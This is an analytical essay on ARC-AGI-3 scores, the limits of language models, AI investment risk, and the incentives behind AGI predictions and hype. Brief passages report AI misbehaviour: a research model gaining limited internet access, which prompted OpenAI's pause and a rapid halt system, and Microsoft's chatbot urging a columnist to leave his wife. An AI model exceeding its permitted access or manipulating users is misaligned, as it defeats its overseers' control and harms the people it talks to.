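Chollet is an unusually useful sceptic because he builds tests that could prove him wrong. He argues that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than the skills it already has. In his first two tests, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The second test, from March 2025, needs several steps of reasoning and takes people about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for the first.

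ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions. Players have to work out by playing what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning. The games use no words or cultural symbols, and people can solve all of them. The score for each level is the number of actions people needed divided by the number the AI took, squared. According to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, an AI that takes 100 steps where a person takes ten scores 1%.

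The way a model is allowed to remember its earlier moves makes a big difference. In the standard set-up, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The alternative uses the developer's own software, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long sessions.

| Model, 2026 | Standard set-up | Developer's memory software |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | – |
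| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | – |

Many reports of Astra's launch compared a score of about 99% with its predecessor's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those figures come from different set-ups, and that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still a very large rise for two months.

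Chollet had objected that models do well only when people build elaborate software around them, so some of the intelligence belongs to the people. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave this some support. Their software made the model write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened in the game. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95% without changing the model. But Fable 5.2's 81.2% came with very little help, so the objection is now much weaker.

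Models may also score well because they have trained on similar puzzles. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model correctly matched numbers to colours using a code that the prompt had not mentioned. The foundation concluded that developers, deliberately or not, had trained models on many ARC puzzles. This makes high scores on ARC-AGI-2 less impressive, perhaps including the score that won the 2026 contest. That score was 91.25%, up from 24% a year earlier (Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026*). Each game in ARC-AGI-3 had to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set.

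Chollet changed his mind in response to the results. In a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he said that pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". After Astra's release, he said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and moved his AGI forecast earlier.

The foundation still doesn't call Astra AGI. It warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it hasn't changed its standard. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The foundation's next test, planned for early 2027, is meant to measure the ability to invent new ideas.

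### What language models still lack

Whether language models can lead to AGI depends on what counts as a language model. If the term covers only models built by pretraining alone, then LeCun, Chollet and most respondents to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's survey seem right that they cannot. Today's systems add reinforcement learning, tools and stored notes, and it is an open question whether these additions are enough to reach AGI.

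**Learning from few examples.** A child hears perhaps 100 million words by adolescence. Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) on about 15 trillion words and word fragments, about 150,000 times as many. Once trained, though, models can now learn quickly in small environments such as games. With OpenAI's memory software, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, and about half as many on average. The comparison is reasonable because the people were members of the public playing for the first time. But a game that rewards the right move immediately is much easier to learn from than a job in which the effects of a decision appear months later.

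**Continuous learning.** Goertzel said GPT-5 was nowhere near AGI partly because it couldn't learn continuously, and the models of late 2026 still can't. The 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores shows how much performance can depend on what a model retains from its own experience. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had traced part of its previous model's poor result to a set-up that discarded the model's reasoning.

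Written notes can replace some of the missing memory. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that learns each game only through its working text and its own files, where it records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. The entry scored about 76% with an openly available model and a single graphics card. But each of these games takes people 20 minutes at most. An agent doing a job for a year would have to find the right note among a year's worth of them, at the moment it was needed.

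**Uneven reliability.** Artificial Analysis measures how often a model that can't answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Pixel Magazine reports that this rate fell from 92% for Astra's predecessor to 51% for Astra, which is a big improvement in one generation but still a high rate. Astra also improved sharply in mathematics, but did worse than its predecessor on customer support for banks and on reasoning about long documents. A company that upgrades to a better model can therefore get worse results on one of its own tasks. AI's mistakes are also harder to predict than people's, which makes them harder to manage with the checks that, as optimists fairly point out, employers already use for human error, since those checks work best when staff know which mistakes to expect.

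**Dependence on verifiable tasks.** The ARC Prize Foundation argues in a paper that reasoning models can automate a field when they have enough knowledge of it and the field gives exact feedback on whether an answer is right. People can reason about subjects they hardly know, so the Foundation thinks the models' apparent intelligence is still tied to their training. The paper was written in April, before Astra, whose mastery of unfamiliar games has weakened the claim that models need enough knowledge of a field.

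The part about feedback has held up better, because a computer can check the results of the games, as it can with proofs and programs. Developers can pay experts to build tests for new fields, and the paper predicts that they will wherever it's profitable, but it's less clear how anyone would write an exact test for good management or a worthwhile research question. Models' weaker results on METR's open-ended tasks suggest that the lack of exact tests matters.

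All four weaknesses have shrunk or have partial workarounds, so none of them proves that the approach will fail. Sceptics also need to set their standard in advance. When Huang declared in September that AGI had arrived, Marcus fairly replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". But Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* points out that Marcus, who had helped to write a definition of AGI, then used ten requirements from a bet instead, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

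### Can AI be a bubble if it works?

A bubble forms when investors pay more for something than its future profits can justify. This can happen even when a technology does everything its inventors promised.

In the 1840s, British investors rushed to buy shares in new railway companies. Prices peaked in 1845, and within five years the shares had lost more than half their value. The companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament had approved. Yet the network roughly tripled in length between 1844 and 1850, and railways went on to transform the country.

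Buying shares in a successful company doesn't protect investors either. Cisco made much of the equipment that carries internet traffic, and its revenue roughly tripled in the 25 years after 2000. But investors had paid so much for its shares during the dot-com boom that the price didn't return to its March 2000 peak until December 2025.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on AI chips that last five years. In the first year, the chips earn $5 million after running costs. If those earnings grow by 50% a year, they total only $66 million before the chips wear out, and the company loses a third of its money. If the earnings double every year, they total $155 million. Demand grows fast in both cases, so strong growth alone doesn't show whether the investment was wise.

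The evidence about AI companies is also mixed. Anthropic's revenue has grown very fast, but it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. Growing companies often lose money, so the loss doesn't prove that investors have overpaid. Better models don't prove that investors paid a fair price either, because if several companies sell equally good models, customers may get most of the benefit through competition.

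A crash in AI investment would probably leave less behind than the railway mania did. Track lasts for decades, while AI chips lose most of their value within a few years. The buildings and power connections would remain useful. A crash would also slow research, which now depends on investors paying for enormous amounts of compute. Progress could then stall for lack of money, and many people would take that as proof that the technology had reached its limit.

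## Why do executives and commentators repeat these claims?

People who invest in AI are paying for a future that others have predicted. Those who make the predictions usually gain from making them, and so do many of those who repeat or attack them. These groups have different incentives and can know different things.

### How a promise can help make itself true

Sociologists of expectations study how beliefs about a technology's future change what people do now. The approach owes much to an editorial by Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) summarises the central idea that a promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make it more likely to come true.

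Predictions about AI progress have an unusually direct effect on whether they come true. A company says that larger models will be more capable, investors pay for the chips, and the company uses them to train a better model. That improvement makes the company's next promise easier to believe. Moore's law, the 1965 forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, had a similar effect. Chipmakers used it as a timetable for planning their factories, which helped to keep it true for decades.

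A promise can't overcome every obstacle, though. The main example in *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) was xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissue in human patients. Brown and Michael interviewed researchers, surgeons and policymakers and held focus groups with the public. Hopes for the technique had once been high, but money and enthusiasm did not remove the risks that patients' bodies would reject the organs and that animal diseases would spread to people.

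Brown and Michael also borrowed the "certainty trough" from Donald MacKenzie's research on nuclear missile guidance. People who produce technical knowledge tend to be unsure of it because they have seen experiments go wrong. People who only use the results are more certain, while outsiders and competitors are also doubtful. The same scientist can also be cautious in the laboratory and confident with investors.

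The pattern only partly fits AI. Executives who buy AI seem more confident than the staff who have to make it work. But Anthropic's employees, who are as close to the technology as anyone, expect far more of it than the public does. Many of them own Anthropic shares, so they may think partly as entrepreneurs. They have also watched several generations of models do better than outsiders predicted, an experience the transplant researchers in Brown and Michael's study never had.

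### Three studies of AI hype

In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) studied how ChatGPT became a sensation, drawing on the websites of six chatbots, statements by 17 prominent technology figures, and 86 New York Times articles published between November 2022 and August 2024. Bareis found four recurring themes. Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge, with ChatGPT's page inviting users to "Ask me anything". Journalists dwelt on disturbing behaviour, such as messages from Microsoft's chatbot urging a Times columnist to leave his wife. They also presented the new products as a battle between technology giants. Public figures predicted either salvation or apocalypse.

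The Times pushed the battle theme further than the companies did. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the paper that he sometimes got concerned when people used the word "race". This is evidence that exaggeration does not always start with the company selling the product.

The study can't show how common any of these themes were, because Bareis hand-picked the final 86 articles from 866 search results, focusing on what chatbots could do. The other results may have included many sober articles. Bareis also defines hype as the promotion of something "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible". Under that definition, calling a claim hype requires showing that it is implausible, which takes evidence about the technology rather than its promoters.

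*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes claims about AGI as "deep hype". Ordinary hype surrounds a product and fades if the product disappoints, whereas deep hype is the promise that a technology will transform civilisation at some undefined date, which is nearly impossible to check and can attract money for much longer. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that vagueness helps sustain the hype, because no single disappointment can refute the promise if nobody agrees what AGI is, what it will do, when it will come or how it will make money.

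That describes some claims well, including Greg Brockman's remark that AGI is a "spiritual concept". It fits others badly, since Musk, Amodei and the AI Futures Project have all given dates against which their claims can be checked. Belsunces Gonçalves also suggests that predicted dates often shift to suit funding rounds and competition, but the paper is theoretical and relies on selected statements. A proper test would compare a large set of dated forecasts with the timing of each company's fundraising. One of the paper's own examples is evidence against the suggestion. In 2011 Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and 15 years and many funding rounds later his estimate is only slightly more optimistic.

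Barkett compared two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. They differ greatly in length and tone, but Barkett finds the same four moves in both:

- The writer disowns the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei explains that he has avoided discussing AI's benefits because companies that do so can sound like propagandists, then does so at great length.
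- AI's arrival appears as the next step in history. Altman sums up years of decisions and spending in three words, "deep learning worked".
- The writer admits to risks, but the admission changes nothing that follows.
- The company seems essential to the future described, although the essay hardly mentions it.

Barkett concludes that the similarity comes partly from the two companies' shared position, not only from their leaders' personalities or tactics. Two essays are thin support for that, as Barkett partly concedes, and the method shows how a text works but not whether it persuades anyone. The third move is also less clear than Barkett suggests. To show that Amodei's caution has no effect, Barkett quotes him as open to 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years, but leaves out the end of the sentence, where Amodei limits his forecast by saying he is "very skeptical" of fitting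 100 years into one.

### What AI company leaders gain and what they know

Leaders of AI companies have to raise money years before they can earn it back from their models. OpenAI announced a $10 billion partnership with Microsoft in January 2023 and raised up to $40 billion in April 2025, at the time the largest funding round by a private technology company. Much of the money for young companies comes from venture capitalists, who, according to Belsunces Gonçalves, openly encourage founders to overpromise. They do this because their business model relies on rare, very large returns. A fund that invests equally in 20 companies and loses everything on 19 still makes five times its money if the last one returns a hundredfold, so a founder who offers only to double the investment is of little use to it.

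The rewards of a bold promise also come sooner than the losses. Brown and Michael point out that a company's shares can rise as soon as its leaders make a promise, but if the promise fails years later, investors, patients or the public bear most of the loss.

Leaders also need political support. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the prospect of AGI has become a reason to put AI ahead of everything else. It cites Eric Schmidt, who has dismissed data centres' effect on the climate because, he said, people aren't set up to coordinate on climate change, so AI offers the best chance of solving it. Politicians can sound more certain than the companies. Amodei had said that AGI "could" come as early as 2026. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said of AI approaching human reasoning, "Now we expect this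 to happen already next year", according to Bareis.

Executives can repeat these claims without lying, because funding can select for people who believe them. Suppose ten researchers honestly expect AGI in 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 30 years, an average of 16.5 years. If investors fund only the three who expect it soonest, the average among people running AI companies is 6 years. Recruitment has the same effect because it also favours believers.

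The same leaders see unreleased models, and their recent forecasts were usually only a little too early, while most other groups underestimated progress. So an outsider who ignored the leaders' forecasts because of their interests would have predicted less accurately than one who took their dates and added some delay.

### Executives who buy AI

Most executives who talk about AI work at companies that buy it rather than build it, and they have to decide how much to spend before anyone knows what it is worth. Copying rivals is often the safest choice for the executive personally. If every bank buys AI and it disappoints, no single chief executive looks foolish, but one who wrongly refused to buy it would be the only one to have made that mistake.

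These executives are also far removed from the day-to-day work. In Mind Matters' *AI and the extraordinary claims made without extraordinary evidence*, the technology writer Jeffrey Funk quotes the head of the software company Box as saying that chief executives are "sufficiently distant from the last mile of work" needed to get value from AI. A chief executive may see AI produce an impressive draft in seconds without seeing that somebody else spends an afternoon correcting it.

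Surveys find that executives report saving more time with AI than non-managers do. The AI consulting firm Section questioned 5,000 white-collar workers. More than 40% of executives said AI saved them over eight hours a week, while two-thirds of non-managers said it saved them less than two, according to OODA Loop's *CEOs say AI is making work more efficient*. Futurism's *Head in the Cloud* adds that 40% of non-managers said it saved them no time.

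The software company Asana asked 1,000 leaders and office workers in Australia to rate how well their organisations were using AI. Executives gave an average score of 75.2 out of 100, and workers gave 58.2 (Lagonsin, 2026, *Australian executives & workers split on AI progress*). The gap was about 12 points in smaller organisations and 23 in those with at least 1,000 employees. Large organisations have more layers of management, so we would expect this difference if distance from the work distorts an executive's view.

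But executives may be right about their own time. They spend much of the week on emails, summaries and presentations, tasks AI does well, and they are more likely to use AI. BCG's *AI at Work* (2026) counted only regular users, of whom 60% of leaders and 42% of non-managerial staff saved at least eight hours a week. That gap is much narrower than the one in Section's survey, so staff who seldom use AI probably account for some of Section's gap.

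All three firms sell software or advice that they can offer as a way to close a gap between managers and staff. But a university survey of 38,375 American adults found a similar pattern. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time saved rises steeply with seniority. Most workers (55%) don't use AI regularly. Just 9% save eight or more hours a week, and they account for over half of all the hours saved. An executive in that small group, whose colleagues are also in it, could easily assume that everyone has the same experience.

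All these figures depend on people's judgement of their own speed, which METR's trial with programmers showed can be badly wrong. They also fit poorly with another survey, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which found that nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. To save more than eight hours in that time, an executive would have to do over six hours' work in each hour spent with AI. Some heavy users may manage this, but it is hard to believe that two in five executives do.

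Yotzov and colleagues also found that executives' expectations were modest when they were asked for numbers. On average, the executives predicted that over the next three years AI would raise their company's productivity by 1.4% and cut its workforce by 0.7%. Their employees expected the workforce to grow by 0.5%. The executives who announce an AI revolution in speeches may be a vocal minority, or they may say something different in a confidential survey.

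Some executives exaggerate how much AI their companies use because investors reward it. In March 2024 two American investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 after the Securities and Exchange Commission accused them of making false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025 prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $40 million. They alleged that he told investors AI was making the app's purchases when workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

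Those cases all concern what a product already did. A regulator can check whether software exists, but it is hard to prove that a forecast of AGI is a lie. American law also gives listed companies some protection for forecasts that come with proper warnings. That protection doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public, so a company preparing to list has a legal reason to be careful, even though it could benefit financially from sounding optimistic.

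### Journalists and commentators

Bold claims attract readers, and headlines have little room for qualifications. *Entrepreneur* turned Amodei's "may" into a firm prediction within a week, and Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" was repeated much more widely than his hedges. In Hendrix (2026), *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, Bareis describes how a journalist who wants clicks will report a big statement by Altman and so help to spread it. Commentators face similar pressure, since a podcast guest who expects superintelligence next year is more entertaining than one who expects slow improvement for 20 years.

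Reporters also depend on companies for interviews, briefings and early access to models, so they have a reason not to offend them. Marché Arends, an investigative journalist, told Hendrix that many of her colleagues had become "stenographers". *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), a pre-ChatGPT study by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen of Oxford's Reuters Institute, gives this some support. It analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets and found that nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

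Neither that study nor Bareis's tested whether reporters with better access write more favorable articles. Companies also make most of the news about AI, so much of the coverage would be about them even if every reporter were independent. And access can give readers information that helps them hold a company to account. For example, Altman's prediction that OpenAI would have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026 came from TIME's interviews.

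### Sceptics and "criti-hype"

People who doubt AI have careers and audiences too. Funk, who calls AI a bubble, wrote a book on spotting investment bubbles. His article ends with an appeal for donations to a centre that examines AI in light of "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", and people who hold that belief have a reason to hope machines fall short of humans. Bareis and Belsunces Gonçalves co-founded a group called Hype Studies, and founders of a new field benefit when its subject is considered important. A critic who has spent years saying that language models are a dead end would also risk their reputation by changing position.

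These interests should be treated the same way as Altman's. The surveys provide evidence for Funk's claim that executives are far from the work, regardless of his motives. He also suggests that some AI companies' sales figures may involve fraud, but that needs accounts or documents to support it.

Critics can also promote a technology by accepting a company's most extravagant claims about it and arguing that the effects will be terrible instead of wonderful. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel called this "criti-hype" in his essay *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021). One of his targets was *The Social Dilemma*, a film that portrayed social media companies as able to steer people's behaviour almost at will, an ability that would appeal to advertisers.

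The same thing can happen with AI. A campaigner who attacks a company for planning to replace all its lawyers has accepted that the product can do a lawyer's job. A useful test is whether the criticism would still matter if the product worked half as well as its maker says. Complaints about a system that wrongly accuses people of fraud would matter even more, while the campaigner's complaint about lawyers would mostly no longer apply. Bareis told Hendrix that even careful criticism uses up attention that could have gone to other problems.

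"Criti-hype" is a fair label only if the original claim was inflated. In 2021, a warning that AI would soon write most of a software company's code would have sounded like an advertisement, but five years later it was true of Anthropic.

### Are warnings of danger a kind of marketing?

Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said that AI could cause human extinction, and have continued to build it. Many critics conclude that the warnings are a sales technique. The AI Now Institute supports a version of this view, arguing that the warnings present flawed systems as all-powerful, which encourages people to use and invest in them. It also argues that they promote the idea of an arms race with China, which helps American companies, and that they reduce the policy debate to whether AI development should speed up or slow down, leaving out other questions about how society should use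 AI.

*AGI Hype*, a forum essay, argues that AI companies gain most when lawmakers worry about AGI. If governments write rules for AGI and it never comes, the industry can sell ordinary AI with few restrictions, because lawmakers spent their effort on the wrong problem. If governments instead regulate existing AI, with rules on copyright, transparency and concentrated power, the industry earns less. If AGI arrives, nobody knows what will happen to anyone's profits. The essay concedes that this argument shows only what would benefit companies, and that there is no way to present evidence of their intentions.

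These arguments describe the effects of the claims better than the motives behind them, because a warning can be sincere and still attract investors. But some direct evidence supports the cynical view. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most powerful models, and a licence is a smaller burden for a rich company than for a new competitor. In March 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models and also set up his own AI company, xAI.

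Commercial interests don't easily explain the fear of AI, which is much older than the AI companies. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that "we should have to expect the machines to take control" at some stage. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on preventing accidents with AI in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic.

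Altman's early warnings about AI may still have served his interests, because OpenAI began as a non-profit that relied on donors and researchers who were worried about AI. In June 2015 he joked that AI would probably destroy the world, but that people would build "great companies" first.

Several executives whose companies sell AI have played down its dangers, which suggests that most executives think frightening the public is bad for business. Nvidia has profited from AI as much as any company, yet Jensen Huang told the New Yorker in 2023 that the technology was "no different than how microwaves work". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon said they were overhyped. Altman said less about extinction as OpenAI's sales grew, and *The Intelligence Age* does not mention it.

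The evidence that AI companies want regulation is mixed. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required safety measures for models costing more than $100 million to train. The bill addressed catastrophic risk, the subject that supposedly suits the industry, but Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it and the governor vetoed it. Their opposition is evidence against the idea that they wanted strict rules about distant dangers, though some companies may still like to talk about regulation as long as they can help write it.

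Some of the people giving warnings have left jobs or risked their own money to do so. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the following year and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later said that it would not take such shares away.

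### The calls to slow down and the pauses of 2026

Bareis notes that no company paused its AI development after the open letter of 2023. This was strong evidence for anyone who thought the warnings were empty, but it is now out of date. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company's most advanced training now runs without a live internet connection, and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

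Idle chips and delayed research cost money, so a company that only wanted to sound dangerous would not need to stop work. But the pauses were short, and any lasting delay to OpenAI's schedule did not prevent it from having a new version of Astra in public use by November. The September pause also followed a specific failure, so it was more like a factory stopping its production line after an accident than the six-month halt that the letter proposed. It shows that OpenAI will accept some cost for safety, but it doesn't show how much, or that its leaders expect a catastrophe.

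Calls for a wider slowdown are harder to interpret. In June 2026 Stan mentioned a call for an AI pause in the headline of an article on Anthropic's code, and by November Chan and Huamani were describing the company's acceleration "amid slowdown calls". A company that asks everyone to stop gives up less than one that stops alone, and a general pause would also protect its lead if it is already ahead. But a pause would hurt a company that needs rapid growth to justify its valuation, so a company with purely commercial motives could favor or oppose one. The AI Futures Project, which has no models to sell, also wants companies to pause.

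### What would distinguish the explanations?

An executive may make the same public claim out of sincere belief, to sell something or to win favourable rules, but these motives lead to different behaviour outside public statements.

| If the warnings are mainly | We should see | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | The same views before there was money in them, and action even when it is costly | Altman and Amodei raised concerns early, and OpenAI paused briefly, but all the companies kept building |
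| Salesmanship | More warnings as companies look for customers, and rivals copying them | Altman's warnings faded as sales grew, and Huang, Zuckerberg and Bezos dismissed the danger |
| A bid for favourable rules | Support for rules that burden small rivals, and opposition to rules that bind the company itself | Altman proposed licences, and three large companies opposed California's bill |

No single explanation fits every claim, and different people in the same company may have different motives. Private documents would help identify those motives. In a May 2015 email that emerged from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and suggested that somebody other than Google should develop it first. This supports the view that his concern was real. But Musk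 was a rich man who feared AI, so even a private email to him was partly a request for support.

A better test is whether a company keeps a promise to stop when a competitor is about to overtake it. Brief pauses by a company near the front don't test this. The California bill doesn't either, because a company could believe that AI is dangerous and still think the bill was badly written.

### Why a motive doesn't make a claim false

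A speaker's motive affects how much we learn from their claim. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive within three years, and an independent expert says it will. If this expert would say so 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, our estimate should rise to about 63%.

Now suppose the speaker runs an AI company and would predict AGI 95% of the time if it were coming and 80% of the time if it were not. The same prediction should raise our estimate only to about 34%, because the speaker would probably have made it either way. But it shouldn't lower our estimate, and concluding that AGI must be far away because an executive predicts it is as bad a mistake as believing everything the executive says.

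An admission against the speaker's interests is much stronger evidence than a claim that serves them. If the same executive said that AGI was not coming within three years, our estimate should fall from 30% to about 10%. Altman's statement in August that OpenAI was "not quite there" was therefore better evidence than most of his predictions. For the same reason, a prominent sceptic's report that a model has done something impressive deserves more attention than an enthusiast's.

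A company's motives matter more when its evidence is harder to check. A mathematical proof that passes the proof checker Lean is valid even if a company published it to impress investors. Motives matter most when readers have to trust a company's account of its private results, as with the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

A commenter on *AGI Hype* said that even if predictions of AGI served mainly as hype and dishonest people had every reason to make them, the commenter would still forecast imminent AGI. That forecast did not depend on what those people said. The author replied that policy should rest on arguments and research from across the field, not on Altman's word, and accepted that reviewing them might well show that AGI is extremely likely.
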